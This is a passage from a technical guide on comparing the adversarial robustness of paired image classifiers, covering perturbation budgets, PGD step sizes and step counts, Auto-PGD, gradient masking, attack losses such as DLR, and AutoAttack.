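The lead changes at every step. We can't infer from the theorem how often this happens with real images, because the proof constructs the data as well as the classifiers. The theorem does show that a lead at a few tested budgets does not guarantee a lead at the budgets between them.

A fine enough grid can rule out a crossing in the measured curves. Between two tested budgets $a < b$, network 1 keeps at least its accuracy at $b$, and network 2 has at most its accuracy at $a$. If

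$$R_1(b) > R_2(a),$$

then network 1 leads throughout the interval. In the CIFAR-10 table, the robust-loss network has 27% at 8/255 and the adversarially trained network has 32% at 4/255, so the table alone does not rule out a crossing between those budgets. Measurements at intervals of 1/510, which Khan and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, would probably settle it.

### How common are crossings?

If one network has lower clean accuracy than another but higher adversarial accuracy at 8/255, their curves must cross somewhere between 0 and 8/255. Many published pairs cross this way, because robust training often lowers clean accuracy. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Khan and colleagues' penalty lowered one classifier's clean accuracy from 73.2% to 65.2%, but the penalised version was clearly ahead at small attack budgets. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*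 suggests that the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy can be read as a difference in the budgets at which networks are most robust, where one of those budgets is zero.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that rankings of published defences also depend heavily on the budget. When they moved away from RobustBench's $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet, all ten networks they ranked shifted by at least two places. When networks have similar accuracy, a small change in accuracy can shift their ranks, but most paired comparisons are concerned with small differences.

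Reporting only one budget has nevertheless been normal. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful and five for a wide range.

### The same two networks at 0.1 and 0.2

A gap can also grow much larger without changing sign. The two Fashion-MNIST networks in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* were adversarially trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. They had the following accuracies under 20-step PGD.

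| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained at a budget of 0.2 is 1.6 points less accurate than the other on clean images, but 2.3 points more accurate under attack at 0.1 and 59.9 points more accurate at 0.2. A reader who saw only the results at 0.1 would think the two nearly equal.

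*Geometry Is Not Robustness* also recorded how the loss rose during attacks at a budget of 0.1. Averaged over 3,000 images, the two networks' loss curves were similar and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at 0.1 were also similar, so average loss was a fair guide to robustness at that budget. The paper concludes that average loss is a poor guide because the accuracies differ by nearly 60 points, but that difference comes from attacks at 0.2. The experiment does show that neither loss nor accuracy at 0.1 predicts the accuracy gap at 0.2.

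Training budgets probably explain most of the difference, since one network had trained against changes of up to 0.2 and the other had not. Risse and colleagues saw a related pattern in networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the margin penalty and adversarial training at 0.1. The slopes of their robustness curves changed at about 0.1, possibly because training had moved the decision boundary just beyond the budget and little further. Two networks meant to differ only in a layer type should therefore have the same training budget, and the curve should extend well past it.

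### Reducing the curve to one number

The median minimal perturbation is the median of $d^*(x_i)$ over the test images, which is also the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. Comparing medians therefore amounts to giving each network its own budget, as Brendel and colleagues did, and comparing those budgets. This requires no budget chosen in advance and avoids floor and ceiling effects unless clean accuracy is below 50%, in which case the median is zero.

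The median is still only one point on the curve. Interpolating linearly between the CIFAR-10 figures of Risse and colleagues gives medians of about 2.5/255 for robust-loss training, 2.2/255 for adversarial training and 2.1/255 for the margin penalty with adversarial training. These medians are close, and adversarial training alone has a slightly higher one than the combination with the margin penalty, despite having only half the accuracy at 8/255.

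The measured median also depends on the attack, and is never lower than the true median. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel value, Brendel and colleagues measured a median of 3.24 for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network with an established attack and 1.15 with their own.

The mean minimal perturbation uses the whole curve, since it equals the area underneath:

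$$\int_0^\infty W(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^*(x_i).$$

However, a few images that are very hard to break can raise the mean considerably, even if the changes needed to break them would be obvious to anyone. Scionis and colleagues propose a related measure, the Defense Optimality Index. It compares a network's curve with the best accuracy that any network in a chosen set achieves at each budget, and adds up the shortfall across budgets. The index ranks networks without a reference budget, but a network's score depends on which other networks are in the set. For comparing just two networks, the median and the two curves are easier to interpret.

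### A procedure for paired networks

1. Choose the main budget before looking at any test results, and state the reason. The customary value makes the result comparable with other papers. If a trial on separate images shows both networks near zero or near their clean accuracy, use the budget at which their average is about 50% instead, and report the customary one as well.
2. Write the budget as an exact fraction of 255 where possible, and enforce it on raw pixel values.
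3. Measure both networks on the same grid of budgets, from zero to the point where both are near the floor. Plot the two curves together and mark the training budget.
4. Report every crossing. If network 1 leads from 0 to 3/255 and network 2 leads from there on, say so, and limit any claim about robustness to the range where it holds.
5. If a summary needs one number, give the median minimal perturbation for each network, with the attack that produced it.

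Fixing the main budget in advance prevents a researcher from trying many budgets and reporting the one with the most favourable gap, which would make a chance difference look real.

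## How many steps are enough, and how large should they be?

Apart from the budget, PGD's main settings are the number of steps $T$ and the step size $\alpha$. If the product $\alpha T$ is too small, the attack cannot reach the edge of the ball. If $\alpha$ is too large, the attack can jump over adversarial examples, as FGSM does.

### Reach

Each step moves a pixel value by at most $\alpha$, so $T$ steps move it by at most $\alpha T$. An attack that starts at the clean image can reach the edge of the ball only if

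$$\alpha T \ge \epsilon.$$

A random start can put a pixel value at the bottom of its allowed range when the most damaging change is at the top, $2\epsilon$ away. To get from any starting point to any corner of the ball, the attack needs

$$\alpha T \ge 2\epsilon.$$

Three rules for the step size are common. Their total travel is as follows.

| Step size | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
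| $\epsilon/4$ | $2.5\epsilon$ | $5\epsilon$ | $25\epsilon$ |
| $\epsilon/10$ | $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | $10\epsilon$ |
| $2.5\epsilon/T$ | $2.5\epsilon$ | $2.5\epsilon$ | $2.5\epsilon$ |

Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ is the only combination whose total travel, $\epsilon$, is less than $2\epsilon$. For a linear classifier, whose gradient signs never change, we can calculate how much this weakens the attack. With a uniformly random start, each pixel value begins between 0 and $2\epsilon$ from its most damaging position, so half of the pixel values cannot reach it. On average, pixel values end up $0.75\epsilon$ from their clean values in the damaging direction, and the attack achieves three quarters of the possible fall in the margin. If the total travel is $r\epsilon$, with $r$ between 0 and 2, the attack achieves a fraction $1 - (2-r)^2/4$ of the possible fall.

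On real networks, the steps must add up to more than the distance a pixel value has to move, because gradient signs change along the way and each step in the wrong direction has to be undone. Under the rule $2.5\epsilon/T$, a pixel value that starts at the wrong end of its range can reach the other end only if no more than about one step in ten goes the wrong way. With 100 steps of $\epsilon/4$, it needs just eight more steps in the right direction than in the wrong one.

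An attack whose steps are too few or too small to reach the stated budget tests both networks at a smaller one. For example, ten steps of 0.4/255 from the clean image cannot change any pixel value by more than 4/255, even if the stated budget is 8/255. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Risse and colleagues, the robust-loss network led the adversarially trained one by 11 points at 4/255 and by 19 points at 8/255. If their attack could have changed pixel values by only 4/255, they would have reported a gap of roughly 11 points at 8/255.

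### PGD that was weaker than FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) investigated a case of this kind in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. In earlier work on tabular security data, they had found that PGD did less damage than FGSM, although PGD is meant to be the stronger attack. One of their datasets was UNSW-NB15, which contains network-traffic records labelled as normal or malicious. They rescaled each of its 43 features to a standard deviation of 1 and attacked a small neural network at ten $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0 to 0.30. To explain the earlier result, they repeated the attack with five step sizes, taking ten steps each time. The table gives the network's accuracy averaged over the budgets, with the total travel added.

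| Attack | Total travel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 71.3% |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

PGD becomes a stronger attack than FGSM between step sizes of 0.02 and 0.05. In the same range, ten steps first become enough to cover the largest perturbation budget. Increasing the total distance those steps can cover from 0.50 to 1.00 makes little further difference.

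Rajhans and Khawarev instead argue that at small budgets the steps overshoot the ball, and that clipping then keeps the attack from ever reaching the edge. But clipping a value that has overshot puts it exactly on the edge. Their original setting, ten steps of 0.01, can move each input value by at most 0.10. That is enough for budgets up to 0.10 but only a third of a budget of 0.30, so the attack falls short at the large budgets. They also attribute the problem to the rescaling of tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images. They recommend a step size of $\epsilon/T$, which lets each value move by at most $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps. This is just enough from a clean start if no gradient sign changes, and too little from a random start.

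The experiment suggests that if a network's accuracy is clearly higher under PGD than under FGSM, the first thing to check is whether $\alpha T$ is large enough.

### Why more steps may not help

Once the attack has enough reach, extra steps of the same size often achieve nothing. Take the earlier one-pixel example, in which FGSM jumped over a dip in the margin, and raise the margin by 0.03 everywhere:

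$$m(d) = 3\,|d - 0.05| - 0.02,$$

with a budget of 0.1. The clean margin is 0.13, and the network misclassifies the image only when $d$ is between about 0.043 and 0.057. PGD with steps of 0.03 from the clean image goes to 0.03, where the margin is 0.04, and then to 0.06, where it is 0.01. As before, the attack then alternates between these two points for as long as it runs. The image survives 10 steps and would survive 10,000. If the attack instead halves its step and continues from 0.06, it moves to 0.045, where the margin is −0.005, and breaks the image.

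This problem is worse with very large steps. With $\alpha = 2\epsilon$, any nonzero gradient moves a pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so the attack tests mostly corners of the ball and few points in between.

Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using seven fixed step sizes from $\epsilon/100$ to $2\epsilon$, and tracked the highest loss found so far. The loss stopped rising after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and extremely small steps did not produce better final results. PGD with 100 steps is therefore not necessarily a stronger attack than PGD with 20.

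### Auto-PGD

Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and halves it when progress stalls. It decides whether to halve at fixed checkpoints, which come closer together as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint.
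2. The attack did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. In the long first phase it explores the ball with large steps, and in later phases it refines the best point it has found. It also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The user chooses only the number of steps.

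Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The six versions were PGD with and without momentum, each at step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$. Every attack maximised the cross-entropy loss and had 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 of the 43 networks. The best of the six could be a different version for each network, which made the comparison harder for Auto-PGD. The most reliable version, PGD with momentum and steps of $\epsilon/4$, left an average accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD.

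Auto-PGD did worse than plain PGD mainly on networks where plain PGD worked best with the crude step size of $2\epsilon$. One of these networks had an adversarial accuracy of 57.31% under plain PGD with that step size and 62.03% under Auto-PGD. Croce and Hein suspect that such networks have misleading gradients, so an attack that jumps between corners of the $\ell_\infty$ ball succeeds as a kind of random search.

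Even an average difference of 0.84 points can matter in a comparison, because the step size can affect two networks differently. The CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison include a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet-34-10, both trained with forms of adversarial training that need relatively little compute. They are not a matched pair, but their accuracies at 8/255 are close enough to show the effect.

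| Attack | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step $\epsilon/10$ | 46.10% | 44.45% | 1.65 |
| PGD, step $\epsilon/4$ | 45.93% | 45.60% | 0.33 |
| PGD, step $2\epsilon$ | 47.45% | 48.83% | −1.38 |
| Auto-PGD | 45.60% | 43.30% | 2.30 |

All four rows have the same budget, loss, number of steps and number of restarts. With a step size of $\epsilon/4$ the two networks look almost equally robust, and with $2\epsilon$ the order reverses. Among the three versions of plain PGD, $\epsilon/4$ is the strongest against the ResNet-18 and $\epsilon/10$ is the strongest against the WideResNet. So an attack with the same step size may not be equally strong against both networks. It is better to run several step sizes on each network and combine the results image by image, as with restarts.

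### Forty-two encoders at 10 and 200 steps

The number of steps can also matter a great deal, even when an attack has enough reach. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features for other systems to use. They kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. They used the same 994 test images for every encoder.

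Their main evaluation used the $\ell_2$ norm, with a radius of 0.25 on pixel values from 0 to 1. For each image, they ran PGD five times with steps of $\epsilon/4$ and five times with steps of $\epsilon/10$, and kept the strongest result. They did this once with 10 steps per run and once with 200. Their measure, survival, is similar to retention but more lenient. It is the share of correctly classified images for which the true class still scores higher under attack than the class that came second on the clean image. An image can therefore survive even if the network now assigns it to a third class.

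Survival for ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, fell from 60.1% after 10 steps to 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, it fell by only 2.0 points. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points. Ten steps of $\epsilon/4$ are already enough to cross the ball, so a limit on how far the attack could move cannot explain these losses. The attack needed the extra steps because the gradient's direction kept changing.

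Survival at 10 steps did not indicate which encoders would lose most from 10 to 200 steps. Huang and colleagues found a Spearman's rank correlation of −0.006 between survival and subsequent loss. This measure is +1 when two orderings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

A different quantity from the same 10-step attack, which they call drift, did predict the loss. For one image, let $g$ be the gradient of the margin between the true class and the fixed rival. Let $D_1$ be the fall in this margin after a single step that uses the whole budget, and $D_k$ the largest fall found by the $k$-step attack or by that single step. Drift is

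$$\rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{L}, \qquad L = \epsilon\lVert g\rVert_2 \text{ under } \ell_2, \quad L = \epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1 \text{ under } \ell_\infty.$$

The denominator $L$ is the most the margin could fall if it were linear. Drift therefore measures how much the iterations add to a single step, relative to the fall predicted from the gradient at the clean image, and is zero for a linear classifier.

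In the one-pixel example above, the slope at the clean image has size 3 and the budget is 0.1, so $L = 0.3$. A single full step leaves the margin at its clean value of 0.13, so $D_1 = 0$. PGD with steps of 0.03 lowers the margin by 0.12, a drift of 0.4. The remaining margin is 0.01, or only 0.033 in units of $L$, so a search that raises the drift by more than 0.033 makes the network misclassify the image. Halving the step is enough, because it raises the drift to 0.45.

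For each encoder, Huang and colleagues took the median drift over all correctly classified images. Their main results under the two norms follow.

| | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.25 | 0.375/255 |
| Steps compared | 10 and 200 | 10 and 100 |
| Loss of survival, ViT-B/16 | 51.7 points | 27.7 points |
| Loss of survival, DINO ViT-S/16 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Rank correlation of drift with loss | +0.811 | +0.819 |

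The $\ell_2$ correlation is reported to three decimals, but the estimate is less precise than that. Many of the encoders are closely related, and when Huang and colleagues resampled whole families of encoders, the 95% interval ran from 0.423 to 0.945. On a separate set of 11 encoders, however, the correlation was +0.882.

The result does not depend on the lenient definition of survival. Huang and colleagues repeated the $\ell_2$ test with Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, counting any wrong label as a success for the attack. Drift again predicted the loss of retention, this time from 10 to 100 steps, with a correlation of +0.833. Retention for a ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network, fell from 55.5% at 10 steps to 28.0% at 100. For a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, it fell from 45.0% to 32.2%, so the ResNet-50 went from 10.5 points behind to 4.2 points ahead. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size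 automatically, but this does not make up for too few steps.

These were mostly ordinary networks, so the budgets had to be tiny to leave them any accuracy. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was less than a twentieth of the customary 8/255. Four encoders trained to resist attack lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 steps at the same $\ell_2$ radius. That is reassuring, but it is probably in part a ceiling effect, because their clean margins were so large relative to $L$ that the attack was unlikely to break many images. The study does not show how much such networks would lose at the larger budgets researchers usually use to compare them.

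Drift is a useful warning sign when comparing two networks, and measuring it takes almost no extra compute, only one more step per image. If the network that leads after a short attack also has the higher drift, a longer attack will probably shrink its lead. But with a rank correlation of 0.81, drift would typically put only about four in five randomly chosen pairs in the right order, so it can't replace the longer attack.

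### A convergence test for a pair

You can check whether an attack has run long enough by running a much larger one and seeing whether the results change. The larger attack should have more steps, more restarts and more than one step size, because each of these can reveal a different weakness in the original attack. Extra steps of a fixed size, such as $\epsilon/4$, let the attack move farther but don't make its search finer, whereas a step size of $2.5\epsilon/T$ shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows, so the total distance the attack can move stays at $2.5\epsilon$. Extra restarts help if the attack gets stuck in different places from different starting points.

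A reasonable schedule for an $\ell_\infty$ comparison has three stages. The compute figures are for two networks and 10,000 test images, with one gradient computation per step.

| Stage | Steps | Step sizes | Runs per step size | Gradients per image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 20 | $\epsilon/4$ | 1 | 20 | 400,000 |
| Main attack | 100 | $\epsilon/4$, $\epsilon/10$ | 5 | 1,000 | 20 million |
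| Check | 500 | $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/40$ | 10 | 10,000 | 200 million |

Auto-PGD can replace one of the step sizes at the same cost, since it also needs one gradient per step.

An image counts as broken if any run at any stage breaks it, so each network's accuracy cannot rise from one stage to the next. Suppose the check lowers the first network's accuracy by $a$ points and the second's by $b$. The gap then changes by $b - a$, whose magnitude is at most the larger of $a$ and $b$. It is sensible to require both $a$ and $b$ to be below a tenth of the gap. For a gap of 2 points, this means the check must break fewer than 20 additional images out of 10,000 for each network.

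Both accuracies should be stable, not just the gap between them. If they fall from 50% and 48% to 45% and 43%, the gap is still 2 points, but the attack has clearly not converged on either network, and the next increase may affect them unequally. If they fall from 50.0% and 48.0% to 49.9% and 46.5%, the attack has nearly converged on the first network only, and the gap has grown from 2.0 to 3.4 points. In either case, the researcher should treat the check as the new main attack and run a larger check.

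Some images that survive a 200-step attack are much more likely than others to be broken by a longer one. Huang and colleagues took images that had survived 200 steps on five of their encoders and attacked them again with 500. The longer attack broke none of the 478 images on which a single step had lowered the margin about as much as the gradient predicted and further steps had lowered it little more. It broke 79 of the 283 images on which a single step had lowered the margin far less than predicted and further steps had lowered it much more. If checking every image would take too much compute, it makes sense to test the second group first.

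Passing the test shows that this kind of search would find few more adversarial examples, but the search may be faulty, for instance because the gradients vanish. The CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy Croce and Hein reduced to 0.00% by changing the loss would have passed easily. With cross-entropy, its accuracy was 85.72%, 85.73% and 85.67% under plain PGD at the three step sizes, and 85.58% under Auto-PGD.

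The check takes ten times as much computation as the main attack, but it can skip every image that the network misclassified from the start or that an earlier stage has broken. If about half the images survive the main attack, the check needs 100 million gradients instead of 200 million. When Huang and colleagues went from 10 to 200 steps, their computing time rose from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, and the longer attack took about 78 million gradients. At that rate, 100 million gradients would take about 52 GPU-hours for networks and images of similar size.

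## How can the same attack test one network less thoroughly than the other?

Attack slack is a network's adversarial accuracy minus its worst-case accuracy, so it measures how much an attack overstates the network's robustness. If each network's slack is $s = R_A - W$, the measured gap is

$$R_1 - R_2 = (W_1 - W_2) + (s_1 - s_2).$$

Equal slacks cancel, however large they are, but any difference between them is added to the measured gap. Suppose the worst-case accuracies are 46% for network 1 and 47% for network 2. If the attack has 4 points of slack on network 1 and 1 point on network 2, the adversarial accuracies are 50% and 48%, so network 1 appears 2 points more robust when it is actually 1 point less robust.

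Slack is usually unknown because worst-case accuracy is unknown. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) could calculate the slack for one small MNIST network, whose exact worst-case accuracy at a budget of 0.4 was 52.40%. Its accuracy under PGD with five random starts was 54.96%, so the slack was 2.56 points.

Identical settings don't make the slacks equal. PGD relies on gradients, and a new layer or training penalty can make one network's gradients less useful without making its predictions any harder to overturn. Researchers call this gradient masking. (A fixed step size can also suit one network better than the other.)

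### Very confident networks

The cross-entropy gradient depends on how much probability the network gives the true class. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y),$$

where the second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1. Every term in it contains the probability of a wrong class. If the margin is $m$, each of those probabilities is at most $e^{-m}$, which is about 0.00005 for a margin of 10 and $4 \times 10^{-44}$ for a margin of 100.

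In exact arithmetic this would not weaken PGD, because a sign step ignores the size of the gradient. But in single precision, the usual 32-bit format, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 at a margin of about 17, and the term that lowers the true class's logit disappears. At a margin of roughly 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so PGD never leaves its starting point. In 16-bit half precision, those probabilities already round to zero at a margin of about 17.

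Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 multiplies every margin by 100 but doesn't change its prediction on any image. The original and rescaled networks therefore have the same worst-case accuracy, yet PGD may find adversarial examples for half the images on one and almost none on the other.

Croce and Hein showed this in the opposite direction by shrinking the logits of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 whose logits were very large. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images each time. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing by a constant made the attack much more effective. On the full test set, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy lowered this network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. The cross-entropy attack therefore overestimated the network's adversarial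 accuracy by at least 39 points.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tested losses that rescale the logits at every step. One divides the logits by the current difference between the two largest. On the same ResNet-18, 100 steps with this loss left 40.15% accuracy, compared with 79.12% for ordinary cross-entropy. Their own version uses the scale that minimizes rounding error relative to the gradient. It lowered the measured accuracy of 14 other CIFAR-10 networks by 0.64 to 3.19 points compared with cross-entropy.

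Yu and colleagues attribute these improvements to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the ResNet-18 but less so for the other 14. Rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives each wrong class, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Jagged, non-differentiable and random components

On a jagged loss surface, the gradient poorly predicts the loss even one step away. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues discuss an extreme case in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), k-winners-take-all, which keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the logits jump. On a network with this component, Croce and Hein measured 39.99% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 20.44% under an attack that uses no gradients.

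Some components, such as one that rounds pixel values, have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get a useful gradient by running the real network forwards and replacing the component with a similar smooth function only when computing the gradient. If a component is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. When only one network in a pair has such a component, running plain PGD on both will probably test that network less thoroughly.

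Ordinary layers cause a milder version of the problem. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative, and max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units in one CIFAR-10 network and 20.60% of its max-pooling units. Correcting for this usually changed accuracy under PGD by about a point or less, probably because PGD's smaller steps switch fewer units at a time.

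### Pursuing the wrong class

An untargeted attack can also fail by focusing on the wrong class. Suppose a network correctly classifies a picture of a frog, with the frog logit 1 above the cat logit and 3 above the lorry logit. Within the budget, an attacker can reduce the lead over "cat" by at most 0.8 but the lead over "lorry" by 3.2, so an attack can succeed, but only by targeting "lorry". In the cross-entropy gradient, "cat" has $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of "lorry", so PGD mostly reduces the lead over "cat" and may well fail.

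A targeted search for each wrong class avoids this. Croce and Hein compared five restarts of untargeted Auto-PGD with nine targeted runs, one for each wrong class in CIFAR-10. Two of the networks they tested had almost identical accuracy under the untargeted attack, 50.33% and 50.26%. The targeted runs lowered the first to 47.44% and the second to 41.74%, widening the gap from 0.07 to 5.70 points. The two networks differ in size as well as training method. Across the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, the reduction ranged from 0.5 to 12.5 points.

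On MNIST the targeted runs were usually slightly weaker than the untargeted attack. It is therefore better to add them than to substitute them.

### Networks without adversarial training

Much of the early work on gradient masking was about defences that caused it, sometimes on purpose. Lee and Chandrakasan found it in conventionally trained networks too. Many of the images that an attack failed on had a loss below $10^{-8}$. They also found that a black-box attack on one of these networks was stronger than a white-box one, which is a sign of misleading gradients because a black-box attacker has less information.

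Their main correction was to attack the surviving images again, aiming at the second most likely class, which keeps the loss large enough for accurate gradients. They also smoothed the ReLU and max-pooling layers when computing gradients. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 for two pairs of conventionally trained networks. For the second pair, the corrected attack also used better-chosen starting points.

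| Network | Standard PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Small network without batch normalisation | 2.55% | 1.67% |
| Same network with batch normalisation | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| WideResNet with spectral normalisation | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| WideResNet with an input-gradient penalty | 12.80% | 12.79% |

Under standard PGD, batch normalisation appears to add 3.7 points of adversarial accuracy, but under the corrected attack the batch-normalised network is slightly behind. Both corrected accuracies are so close to zero that they are little evidence of which network is more robust. In the other pair, spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify its input, while the penalty discourages steep loss gradients. Correcting the attack widens the penalised network's lead from 5.3 to 10.5 points.

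One reason is that networks differ in confidence. Large weights inflate the logits, which makes a network more confident, and weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps weights small. When Lee and Chandrakasan corrected only for near-zero losses, accuracy under PGD fell by 0.87 points for a small network trained without weight decay and by 0.19 points for one trained with it. Width can also matter. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, a network 16 times as wide as another was 10.14 points more accurate before correction and 0.41 points more accurate afterwards.

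Adversarial training reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In the same study, correcting the attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet by 0.76 points. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings.

### Losses that resist rescaling

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, is the margin with its sign reversed:

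$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y.$$

The gradient of the margin loss contains no probabilities, so a network's confidence alone does not make it vanish. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies the loss by the same constant, and extreme rescaling could still cause numerical problems.

Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin loss by another difference between logits:

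$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Neither adding a constant to every logit nor multiplying them all by a positive constant changes it. The table shows both operations on an image whose true class has the first logit.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
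| 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.42 | −1.0 | −0.53 |
| Plus 5: 7.0, 6.0, 5.1 | 0.42 | −1.0 | −0.53 |
| Times 100: 200, 100, 10 | $4 \times 10^{-44}$ | −100 | −0.53 |

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on 43 networks. The networks' average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss made much more difference than adapting the step size.

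The choice of attack still matters for newer training methods. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes one that gave strong resistance to standard gradient attacks but near-zero accuracy under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. A comparison based only on cross-entropy PGD would have greatly overstated the method's robustness.

Neither the margin loss nor DLR solves the problem of the wrong competitor, since both concentrate on whichever wrong class currently has the largest logit. Recent work has tried to make a single untargeted attack nearly as strong as a set of targeted ones. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, measure the margin in probabilities instead of logits:

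$$L_{\text{PM}} = \max_{i \ne y} p_i - p_y.$$

The gradient of the new loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the true class's probability $p_y$ and one that raises the strongest competitor's. On 29 highly ranked networks from RobustBench, the new loss generally reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy, DLR or the margin loss, by up to about 1.5 points more than the best of them. However, all 29 networks were adversarially trained. As $p_y$ approaches 1, this gradient vanishes just as the cross-entropy gradient does, so a very confident network would still need its logits rescaled.

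*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) combines existing losses instead. Its attack initialises Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. An improved version also moves away from an unlikely class in its first few steps. The results on one CIFAR-10 WideResNet were as follows:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Time |
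|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Improved version | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The improved version comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. It is a good choice for repeated tests during development, but the targeted attack would still be worth running for a final comparison of two networks that differ by a few tenths of a point.

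### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to one network

AutoAttack guards against several of these failures at once by combining four different attacks:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, run against nine wrong classes.
3. A targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

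Each of the four attacks sometimes fails badly. In Croce and Hein's tests on deterministic networks, the cross-entropy attack fell as much as 89 points behind the best attack, Square Attack 70, FAB 59 and targeted DLR just under 12. The combination works because the attacks tend to fail on different networks.

AutoAttack also overestimates adversarial accuracy by different amounts on different networks. Xie and colleagues tested ten CIFAR-10 networks with a combination of 17 attacks. Accuracy was 0.99 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack on one network, and between 0.07 and 0.18 points lower on the other nine. AutoAttack therefore overestimated the first network's accuracy by at least 0.99 points, which is enough to matter when comparing networks whose measured accuracies differ by 1 point.

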